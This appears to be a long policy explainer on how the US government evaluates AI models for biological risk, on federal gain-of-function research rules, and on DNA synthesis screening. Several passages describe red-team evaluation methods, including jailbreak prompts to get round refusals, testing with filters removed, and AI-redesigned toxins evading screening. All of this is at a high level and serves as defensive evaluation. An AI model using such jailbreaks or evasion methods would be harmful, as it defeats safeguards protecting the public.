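In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the same three areas as the focus of tests that leading American developers agreed to in May 2026.

CAISI needs such agreements because it cannot require developers to hand over a model. The safety institute signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The 2026 agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its public release, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that quotes NIST's announcement. They also allow for classified testing. CAISI will study some models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what someone could do after stealing a model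 or getting around its filters.

The administration has not disclosed the details of the agreements, including what the companies have promised, or what it would do if a model did alarmingly well on tests for biological risk.

Other agencies contribute through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce that the safety institute set up in November 2024 and that CAISI now oversees. Its members include the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. Both have expertise that would help with biological testing, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

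According to NIST, CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models for USAi, the government's shared AI platform. Companies that want to sell to federal agencies have a reason to cooperate with these evaluations, but a university laboratory that releases a genome model for free does not.

### What a biological evaluation measures

CAISI has published little about how it tests for biological risk, but companies and outside evaluators have described their own methods.

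The simplest test is an exam. In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a filter for biological content switched off. The exam used fixed sets of questions on expert-level biology and knowledge relevant to biosecurity, and GPT-5.5 scored higher than any of the human experts. It also did well on longer tasks that it carried out as an agent, but those results were less conclusive.

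Other tests measure how well a model can work out why a protocol (a step-by-step laboratory procedure) has failed, which is a large part of a scientist's skill. In April 2025, researchers from SecureBio, MIT and elsewhere asked OpenAI's o3 to troubleshoot complex virology protocols. According to CSIS, o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists it was compared with. Its successors are considerably more capable.

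A third approach is to measure how much a model helps people, especially novices. Anthropic ran such a trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, asking participants to work on planning and acquiring a biological weapon. The company had decided in advance that a score of 80% would mean a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. One participant, an Anthropic employee, scored 91%, but the average was below 80%. Such trials come closer to measuring the real danger than an exam does, though they still assess a plan rather than a working weapon.

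Finally, evaluators check whether a model refuses dangerous requests. SecureBio's BioTIER test has 542 prompts, which experts sorted into three groups: the most dangerous topics, risky topics that verified researchers should be able to ask about, and ordinary biology. The test includes ordinary biology because a model that refused every biology question would seem safe but be useless to biologists. Safeguards can change after release, so the results of a single refusal test may not hold later. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of the ordinary biology prompts in October and 57% in early November.

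It is hard to estimate the chance of an attack from any of these scores. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines the gap between the scores and that risk. A model may pass every test and still not help a novice who can't keep cells alive. But assessments can also understate the risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people supposedly can't learn from instructions. Their counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

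### The published results

In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published results from joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including tests on biology. The biology tests used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about research tasks such as working with DNA sequences and finding the mistake in a protocol. Both companies have since replaced those models several times.

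More recently, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers and published the results in July in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

For the biology part, CAISI asked a private set of sensitive questions, both directly and with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. AI graders decided whether each answer fully complied with the request. CAISI also measured each answer's detail by counting how many keywords it contained from a checklist for that question.

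GLM-5.2 answered the biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models in the test, but less often than the other Chinese models. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI presents the biology rates in charts and does not describe the questions, presumably because publishing them would be dangerous. It gives more detail about the matching cyber test, which used 30 requests and 30 public jailbreaks.

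The biology test scores compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a model that confidently made up an unworkable method would look as dangerous as one that gave a correct method.

Part of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models may come from filters rather than the models. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any separate filters the developer runs, but it tested GLM-5.2 without any filters Z.ai may use on its own service. This still seems a fair way to test an open-weight model, because anyone can run it without those filters. Users can also remove its refusals altogether, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

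The assessment includes no score for GLM-5.2's knowledge of biological weapons. Its closest measures are two general science tests that mix biology with chemistry and physics. CAISI switched off the American models' separate filters for these tests.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level questions (%) | FrontierScience, olympiad questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4 | 73.5 |
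| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5 | 79.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9 | 83.0 |

The margins of error are about two points on the first test and three on the second, so many of the differences are too small to be meaningful. GLM-5.2 has roughly as much scientific knowledge as the American models. The clearer difference is that it answers dangerous questions more readily.

### No published test of a biological AI model

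All of these are language models. NIST's public list of CAISI's work up to June 2026 includes an evaluation of another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, but does not seem to include one of a genome or protein model. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (November 2026) described NIST's work on the risks of AI design tools as part of a DNA screening program, but did not mention any test of such a tool.

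CAISI may have tested a biological model privately. It can work in classified settings, and it has good reason not to publish instructions for making a genome model more dangerous. But its known agreements are with companies that make language models, and a fixed set of questions in English can't test a model that outputs DNA.

In October 2024, before the revocation, the safety institute published its request for information on what it called "chem-bio AI models". It defined the class very broadly and set no compute threshold. The examples included large models trained on biological data, protein design tools, automated laboratory platforms and tools for designing viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. The institute asked how to assess dangerous abilities in these models, how to reduce misuse, and what might happen when they work with other AI models.

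Comments closed on December 3, 2024, seven weeks before Trump took office. CAISI does not appear to have issued any guidance based on them.

The second text was NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of draft guidelines for developers. The safety institute published a second draft in January 2025, days before the revocation, and added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The term "dual-use foundation model" comes from Executive Order 14110. Evo 2 and the largest ESM3 have enough parameters to qualify, but it is unclear, as it was under the order, whether they meet the other conditions.

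The comment period ended in March 2025, and NIST does not seem to have finished the draft guidelines. Even a final version would have been voluntary. The request for information covered thousands of small research tools, while the guidelines covered at most a handful of very large models. CAISI has not publicly chosen between these definitions or proposed its own.

### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for what it calls "covered frontier models". A developer can

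- ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as one;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
- help the government choose those partners, which get the model early to support secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and utilities.

A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

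Whether a model is "covered" depends on its "advanced cyber capabilities". Agencies measure these with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are over the threshold. The order does not use training compute, training data or any biological test. Developers could work out for themselves whether they had to report under Biden's order, but now they have to ask. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that developers have little ability to challenge the answer.

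Evo 2 could not meet this definition, however dangerous it became, because it writes DNA rather than computer code. A language model could qualify, and the government might then use its 30 days to test for biological risk as well. The order neither forbids nor calls for such testing. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and does not name CAISI.

The White House finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), so it might be broader than the order. Government officials went through it with companies on August 4. Three people familiar with the policy said that it concerned cybersecurity risks and did not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’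 models*). That would again exclude Evo 2.

The administration had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued on September 1 to obtain the framework and to learn which companies are participating and what legal authority it rests on.

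The government may reorganize this work. The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It isn't clear what part, if any, the force will have in testing models for biological risk.

### Is it a licensing system?

The government has also acted without a company's consent. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on July 1. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. Officials approved some of those partners one by one, according to the Chinese news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

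Nothing public shows that biology played a part in either case. 高 links the government's change of attitude to cybersecurity risks. Leicht's commentary *Locked Down* describes long negotiations in which Anthropic had to demonstrate the classifiers that make Fable 5 refuse dangerous requests before officials accepted the model's release. It does not specify which requests. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its standards for judging models and the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic.

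Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a "de facto" licensing system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, describes it in 高's report as "soft compliance", because a company can't realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a threat to national security. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, argues that the executive branch is now deciding, without authority from Congress, which companies can release their products.

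Section 3(c) of the order states that section 3 does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It sets no penalty for a developer that stays out of the framework.

Both accounts are right about part of the system. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers untouched, including export control. So although Order 14409 did not create a license, Commerce was still able to take two models off the market. For a company with a very capable closed model, the safest course is probably to volunteer. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, similarly describes the framework as voluntary with mandatory implications.

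In some ways this is worse for developers than a license, because licensing laws usually have published criteria and a way to appeal. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, mainly objects that the administration uses broad discretion in place of ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, objects instead that the order set up the structure for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. A law with public standards might satisfy both. By the end of June, some in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Biden's order required companies to report but did not let Commerce delay a release.

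The argument about licensing has so far been mostly irrelevant to biological AI models, because the framework does not seem to cover them and neither of the June interventions involved one.

### The case for testing biological design tools

In a 2025 paper, CSIS proposed that CAISI test the most powerful biological design tools, with help from TRAINS and from AI safety institutes abroad. CAISI would look for what the paper calls high-impact capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen or changing an existing one so that DNA suppliers' screening misses it.

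Developers' own precautions are rare and easy to undo. The developers of Evo 1, like those of its successor, Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Within weeks of Evo 1's release, other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses came from a harmless family, but the same method could work with dangerous ones. Epoch AI surveyed 370 biological models and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguards, such as filtered training data, limits on access or a safety evaluation, though many of the others are small tools that probably don't need any.

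To avoid burdening researchers, CSIS proposes testing only the strongest tools, chosen by measures such as training compute and dataset size. This would bring back something like the 10^23 threshold, but to select models for testing rather than to require reporting. Any fixed threshold would need regular updates, because the training compute of the top biological tools grew almost 21-fold a year from 2017 to 2021 and has grown two- to threefold a year since.

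CAISI's focus on "commercial" AI systems is another obstacle to testing biological models. A nonprofit led the development of Evo 2, and EvolutionaryScale released an open version of ESM3 under a noncommercial license. It was unclear in 2025 whether CAISI's remit covered either model. CSIS wanted CAISI to interpret "commercial" broadly enough to include models from universities and nonprofits, and those released under noncommercial licenses. Otherwise, CAISI would leave out many of the most capable biological models.

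In March 2025, the National Academies found that existing tools could not design a self-replicating pathogen and that there was probably too little data on viruses to train a tool that could. These findings could support the objection that the danger is still hypothetical, while CAISI's job is to deal with "demonstrable" risks. CSIS accepted this assessment of the tools at the time, but quoted an expert who expected them to improve substantially within three to five years as researchers collected better data.

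Part of that improvement came sooner. Later in 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. These viruses are harmless to people, and designing one that infects humans would be much harder. Still, the result makes an assessment from early 2025 hard to rely on, and a government test could replace it.

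The paper recommends that the strongest tools "should require testing", but CAISI has no power to require it. It would have to ask developers to volunteer before release, or download the model afterward. It downloaded and tested GLM-5.2 after release, and could do the same with Evo 2 today without an agreement or a new law. Testing after release can't stop anyone from getting an open-weight model, but CAISI could still use the results to warn DNA suppliers what to look for and show the developers of the next model which data to leave out.

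CAISI would also need people who can design such tests, and laboratories that can check some of the results safely. When CSIS made its proposal, the White House was asking Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million, or nearly 30%, and reportedly to eliminate almost 500 jobs there.

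## How does federal research policy treat biological design done only on a computer?

Federal research policy allows scientists to use government money to design a more dangerous virus on a computer, but not to build one. The White House set this rule in July 2026, in a policy that President Trump had ordered the year before. The policy's only restriction on purely computational work concerns foreign partners, and it applies even if the model is harmless.

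### From the 2025 order to the 2026 policy

Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on May 5, 2025. It deals mainly with dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful, and it mentions neither AI nor computers. Agencies had to suspend this research in the United States and stop funding it in countries of concern. OSTP, the White House science office, had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 rules on dual-use research, which people could also misuse to do harm. The order also led to the new screening policy for synthetic DNA.

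Two days later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced that it would no longer accept applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The suspensions eventually covered 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise But*, the biosecurity nonprofit NTI welcomed parts of the order but warned that it threatened research that protects Americans from biological threats.

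OSTP approved the replacement on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

### What the policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere in the world. Research with a biological agent falls into this category if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

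- making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules;
- disrupting a useful immune response or making a vaccine less effective;
- making the agent resist treatments or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
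- creating or restoring an extinct or eradicated agent.

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses in farm trade.

Earlier policies relied heavily on lists of pathogens. The new one covers any microbe, infectious material or toxin that can cause disease or other harm, as well as harmful components of microbes, whether natural or synthetic. These are all physical things, so a DNA sequence stored on a computer does not seem to count as a biological agent.

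A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. Agencies can fund it only after a new government-wide review board has examined it. Researchers must also change their experiments as needed to make sure no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place.

### Whom it binds

The policy applies to federal funding agencies, institutions that receive federal money for life-science research, and lead scientists who receive or apply for it. Before applying, a scientist must decide whether the project meets either definition and confirm the answer in writing. An official at the institution then certifies the application. If it later emerges that a funded project may be dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop work at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

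Violators can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years, though CITI Program, which trains research staff, notes that these penalties are not automatic. Agencies must also state in each award that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This makes it easier to bring a fraud case under the False Claims Act against a recipient who lies about complying.

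The policy is less strict about privately funded research. A university with federal life-science funding must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research it does with other money, but the policy does not forbid that research. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, although ignoring this advice may count against it if it later applies for a federal grant or contract. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new law. Trump's order had called for a strategy on privately funded research, and a proposal for any legislation needed, by about November 1, 2025. In July 2026, the government was still promising that a working group would explore the options.

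Even for grant recipients, much of the policy was not yet operating in late November 2026. Agencies had 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance, though another passage of the policy allows 180 days, until January 16, 2027. A week after the November date, Harvard Medical School's tracker still listed the policy as a future change and advised institutions to watch for guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the paused projects will stay paused until the guidance and the review board are in place.

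The guidance matters because the policy's wording is vague. The vagueness worried even some scientists who favor tighter rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict, Huxiu reports. In September, David Gillum of Arizona State University and Rebecca Moritz were asking researchers and safety staff which parts needed clarifying, according to the Pandora Report (2026), a biosecurity newsletter.

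### The two sentences on computation

The policy deals with computational design in two sentences. Under the first, it applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a biological agent that results from *in silico* research and would meet either definition. This adds little, because the same experiment would be covered if a person had designed the agent without a computer, but it does prevent a researcher from arguing that an AI-produced design falls outside the rules.

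The policy does not prohibit purely computational research "unless it involves an entity of concern". Such research includes work to develop models or to design new biological agents with them.

Federal research policy still applies to biological design done only on a computer, even though it doesn't prohibit such work. The policy counts genomics and bioinformatics as life-science research, and institutions with federal funding must check all their life-science research against the policy's definitions. A scientist who wants a grant to train a genome model therefore has to sign the form.

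The review board probably doesn't also have to examine a model that designs pathogens, because both definitions require research "with a biological agent", and a model is not one. CITI Program also reads the requirements as applying only when someone plans to make or modify an agent, or when an entity of concern is involved. Someone could still argue for review, because the second sentence says only that such work isn't prohibited, and "potential" gain-of-function research isn't prohibited either. The agencies' guidance could settle the point.

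The phrase "entity of concern" has a geographical meaning here. Research involves such an entity if it takes place

- in a country of concern; or
- anywhere else outside the United States, if an institution or individual of concern carries it out.

The director of national intelligence and the secretaries of state, agriculture and health had until November 17 to draw up the list. They need to publish it only "as appropriate", and no public list seems to have appeared by early December. Trump's order gives China as an example of a country of concern. Under this definition, a scientist from a listed foreign university who works in an American laboratory would not trigger the restriction.

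### Three grant applications

Suppose a university laboratory asks NIH for money to train a protein model that predicts which mutations would help an influenza virus escape human antibodies. The policy would allow the project. The lead scientist would have to sign the form, but would probably not need the review board's approval. Nobody would have to test the finished model for dangerous abilities, and the laboratory could let anyone download it. But if the laboratory planned to produce its training data by mutating live viruses, that work would be an ordinary experiment, and the definitions would apply to it.

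Suppose the laboratory also wants to build the viruses that its model rates as best at escaping antibodies. It would be trying to defeat a useful immune response, and the release of such a virus could have terrible consequences, so NIH could not fund the proposal and the review board could not approve an exception. A more cautious plan, perhaps using weakened viruses, might qualify as potential gain-of-function research. The scientist and a university committee would then have to assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. The board would normally have 90 days to make a recommendation.

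The laboratory could also apply for federal money only for the modeling and let others build the viruses. Another laboratory could not use federal money to build them. A university with federal life-science funding could build them with private money but would have to report the work. A company with no federal funding could build them without breaking this policy. Other laws might still apply, such as the rules on possessing certain listed pathogens.

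Building a virus designed with AI is not always prohibited. The viruses designed with Evo in 2025 would count as biological agents because the definition includes harm to any living organism. But they infect only bacteria, so they are unlikely to cause significant harm to society.

In the third case, the laboratory again wants only to train the influenza model, but a partner at a Chinese university would do part of the work in China. Assuming China is on the list of countries of concern, NIH could not fund the project. The ban on research in those countries covers all life-science research, dangerous or not, so NIH would have to refuse even if the model only predicted how wheat proteins fold.

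The restriction covers where the research happens and who does it, but largely leaves out who gets the result. If the American laboratory trained the model alone and published its weights, the would-be partner in China could download them. Existing export controls remain in force, but the research policy adds no rule about access to a finished model.

### What the 2024 policy said

Biden's White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* on May 6, 2024. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but Trump ordered its revision or replacement the day before. This policy also left *in silico* research outside its scope, though it came with advice for researchers.

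The National Academies' *Navigating the Benefits and Risks of Publishing Studies of In Silico Modeling* (2025) reproduces the relevant passages of federal policy. The government encouraged institutions to oversee the development of models that could directly enable someone to design a new biological agent or toxin, or a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. This advice applied regardless of who funded the research. The accompanying guidance gave examples, including tools that predict which changes would make such a pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or better at escaping antibodies.

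The influenza model in the first application would fit that description closely. The 2024 guidance would have encouraged its developers to assess how others might misuse it, consult the funding agency, and consider publishing only part of the work or none of it, but they would have faced no penalty for ignoring the guidance.

The 2026 policy has no equivalent advice for models. A scientist working alone on a dangerous model therefore has less voluntary guidance than before, but the same legal duties. The new policy is stricter only about foreign partners, for which it sets a binding condition on funding.

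### A group to monitor AI and biology

OSTP promised in the policy to convene an interagency group to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet, including *in silico* research. The policy gives the group no power to review a project or a model, sets no deadline for its first meeting and does not require it to publish anything. Nextgov therefore seems too generous in describing the group as an oversight body that would review how scientists use and develop the technology.

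OSTP does not appear to have announced the group's members, a meeting or any findings as of early December 2026. The group's work could still influence later rules, because OSTP must review the policy at least every four years and consider new technologies.

### Should computation be exempt?

The government did not explain in the policy why it left computational work alone. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) wrote in an official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that the policy was not meant to impede basic or applied research, including research that advances biotechnology.

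*Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (National Academies, 2025) describes an April 2025 workshop at which Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology argued for treating AI-generated designs differently from organisms. Designs are hypotheses, in Stuart's view, and become a concern as biological agents only when someone physically makes them. AI tools help scientists develop vaccines and antibodies quickly, and they work well on simple tasks with plenty of data, such as designing small proteins that bind to a target. But Stuart, like the National Academies in March 2025, thought there was too little data for them to design a highly transmissible virus. The Evo viruses have since weakened that argument, though researchers still had to build and test them.

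Restrictions can also hold back useful research. At the workshop, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that scientists know too little about H5N1 bird flu partly because research on it has been hard to do. Gronvall later said the 2026 policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease, according to Huxiu. The exemption keeps computational research out of most of that dispute.

Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory was more worried about computation. She told the workshop that powerful biological threats "may not come from nature, but from code", and that simulation tools were developing faster than the norms for sharing them. Her concern is the strongest reason to doubt a rule that applies only once someone does a laboratory experiment. Although a funding agency can refuse to fund work on a virus, it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and malicious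 users are unlikely to seek federal funding.

The policy partly recognizes the danger of biological design done only on a computer, since its definition of harm to society includes an "information hazard", or harm that can come from knowledge itself. A set of workable pathogen designs seems to qualify, yet the policy does not prohibit anyone from producing one on a computer. That leaves much of the protection to the companies that make DNA, but the Congressional Research Service reports that NIST has warned their screening tools might miss AI-designed sequences.

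Reviewing every computational project would probably waste a lot of time. The National Academies reported that most of the computational biology discussed at a workshop raised little concern. But it also found that the dual-use policies of the time, which focused on laboratory work, were not effective for judging the risks of computational studies.

Stuart suggested an "if-then" approach to publication, between a general exemption and a general review. For example, if a model could reliably design a new pathogen, experts would have to review it before its developers published it. Someone would first have to test the model for that ability, which the 2026 policy does not require.

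## What does DNA synthesis screening require, and does it reach model developers?

DNA synthesis screening puts duties on buyers and sellers of made-to-order DNA, but not on developers of biological AI models. The White House's National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), dated November 5, 2026, applies only to buyers with federal life-science funding. Bills in Congress would make screening mandatory for the rest of the market, but none has become law.

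### Why the checks come at the DNA order

DNA synthesis screening is older than AI design tools. In 2002, scientists built poliovirus from chemicals, which showed that someone could make a dangerous virus without getting a sample of it. Private organizations responded first, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). By the mid-2000s, they had written screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily.

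AI later gave the government another reason to care about these orders. In OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the Biden White House introduced its screening rules as a way to manage the risks of AI while still benefiting from it in synthetic biology.

Screening DNA synthesis orders works the same way whether a sequence came from Evo 2, a published paper or a person typing letters. It still works after a developer has released a model's weights, which can't be taken back. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls synthetic DNA an "outstanding" chokepoint for governing biotechnology. Their biosecurity organization, Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and DNA to stay cheap and easy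 to get for legitimate customers.

### The 2024 framework and its long replacement

OSTP released the framework on April 29, 2024. It bound federally funded laboratories through the terms of their grants, and suppliers could ignore it if they were willing to lose those customers.

Suppliers that followed the federal screening framework had to check every stretch of 200 DNA letters in an order for "sequences of concern", meaning those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They could use commercial, open-source or in-house software, according to *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security website for buyers and suppliers. From October 13, 2026, the stretch was to shrink to 50 letters. Three DNA letters code for one amino acid, so each stretch would cover about 16 amino acids instead of about 66. Checking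 shorter stretches catches smaller parts of a dangerous gene but causes more false alarms, because harmless organisms share many short sequences with their dangerous relatives.

The first parts of the framework took effect on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered that it be revised or replaced. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) noted the order on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* and promised to update the page when the new version was ready.

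Nobody had clearly repealed the framework, but agencies had little reason to enforce rules they expected to replace within three months. The replacement took 18 months. In a June 2026 letter to OSTP, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) noted that more than 400 days had passed and that it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. The date for the change to 50 letters passed about three weeks before the replacement came out.

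### One order under the new policy

Suppose a university laboratory with an NIH grant has used a protein model to design an enzyme 400 amino acids long. To make and test it, the laboratory needs a gene of about 1,200 letters. Once the policy is in full effect, the order will go roughly like this:

1. The laboratory chooses a company from a public list of "Adherent Suppliers", which the Department of Health and Human Services will maintain together with the Department of Agriculture.
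2. The supplier verifies who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.
3. The supplier submits the sequence to a screener that NIST has verified. This applies to orders of 50 or more letters.
4. The screener looks for sequences of concern, using a list and an algorithm that NIST maintains.
5. If the screener flags the order, it reports this directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier also investigates, and reports any concern that it can't resolve.
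6. The supplier keeps the screening records and its exchanges with the customer for at least eight years.

A flag doesn't mean the customer has done anything wrong, since vaccine researchers often need pieces of dangerous viruses. NIST still has to write the reporting procedures and timelines, which will determine how long these researchers wait.

The biggest change, as CITI Program notes, is that NIST will write standards and check whether screeners meet them, instead of relying mainly on suppliers' word. It will also red-team both screeners and suppliers.

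Laboratories can also make DNA themselves with a benchtop synthesizer, which prints short pieces on demand without an outside company. The old framework covered the sale of these machines. Under the new policy, according to NTI, the machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. But this requirement applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that many older ones are already in laboratories (王). The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, but doesn't require it.

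### Penalties, and when they begin

The penalties fall on the buyer and resemble those in the July research policy, including up to five years without new federal money. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control how their staff buy DNA.

As with the research policy, a university that lies about its compliance also risks a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. An honest mistake would not normally lead to liability, because the Act requires that the person knew the claim was false or acted recklessly.

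A supplier that fails to screen mainly risks losing its federally funded customers, and the policy imposes no comparable fine.

The new screening system isn't running yet. Its requirements phase in over 340 days, with the last due around October 11, 2027. Before laboratories can buy from a verified supplier, NIST has to write the standards and verify some screeners, and the health department has to publish its list. The policy has already replaced the 2024 framework, but the health department's voluntary 2023 screening guidance remains until the new system is fully running. As of early December 2026, federally funded laboratories therefore don't appear to have an enforceable duty to use a screened supplier.

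### What the policy leaves out

The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so whether their orders get screened will depend on the supplier. NTI describes screening "every order" of 50 or more letters as a condition of certification, but also says that nothing requires a supplier to screen its privately funded customers, even if it also serves buyers the policy covers. The second reading seems more likely, because the policy only calls for implementation that "encourages" its use for all orders. Many suppliers may still screen everyone, if only because running two systems is inconvenient.

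Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The White House acknowledges in the policy's preamble that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. Kevin Esvelt hopes the policy will push companies to screen all their customers anyway, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get dangerous DNA.

NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", which matters because every part of the system depends on NIST. If it verifies screeners slowly, suppliers can't qualify, and the government would have to delay the buying requirement or leave laboratories with very few suppliers. Universities will also have more work, and Esvelt expects much of it to fall on their biosafety officers.

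A future president could also revise the policy, just as Trump replaced Biden's framework. The policy covers only one way of obtaining dangerous DNA, which is ordering it. Gronvall notes that scientists can modify existing DNA in many ways, and would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural pandemics.

### No duty on model developers

The Congressional Research Service wrote in November 2026 that the policy places responsibilities on suppliers and their customers, and "not necessarily" on the developers of biological design tools or of the AI models behind them. The duties that CITI Program and NTI describe all concern buying, selling or screening DNA, not training or releasing a model.

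A model developer can still come under the policy if it buys or sells synthetic DNA. If the Arc Institute used a federal life-science grant to order DNA that Evo 2 had designed, it would have to choose an Adherent Supplier, as would a laboratory that had never used AI. A company that sold both a design tool and synthetic DNA would have to meet the conditions for the DNA if it wanted federally funded customers, but it could release the tool without testing it or telling anyone.

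The policy applies to the DNA sequence a customer orders, so it doesn't need to define a biological AI model. This avoids the problem that Biden's executive order had with the words "primarily" and "broad data". The policy's effectiveness then depends on whether screeners can recognize a dangerous sequence that an AI model has changed.

### Can screening software recognize redesigned proteins?

*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, explains that most screening systems compare an order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. This works when the order resembles something in the database. But a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. An AI model might therefore produce a version of a toxin that still works but that the software doesn't recognize.

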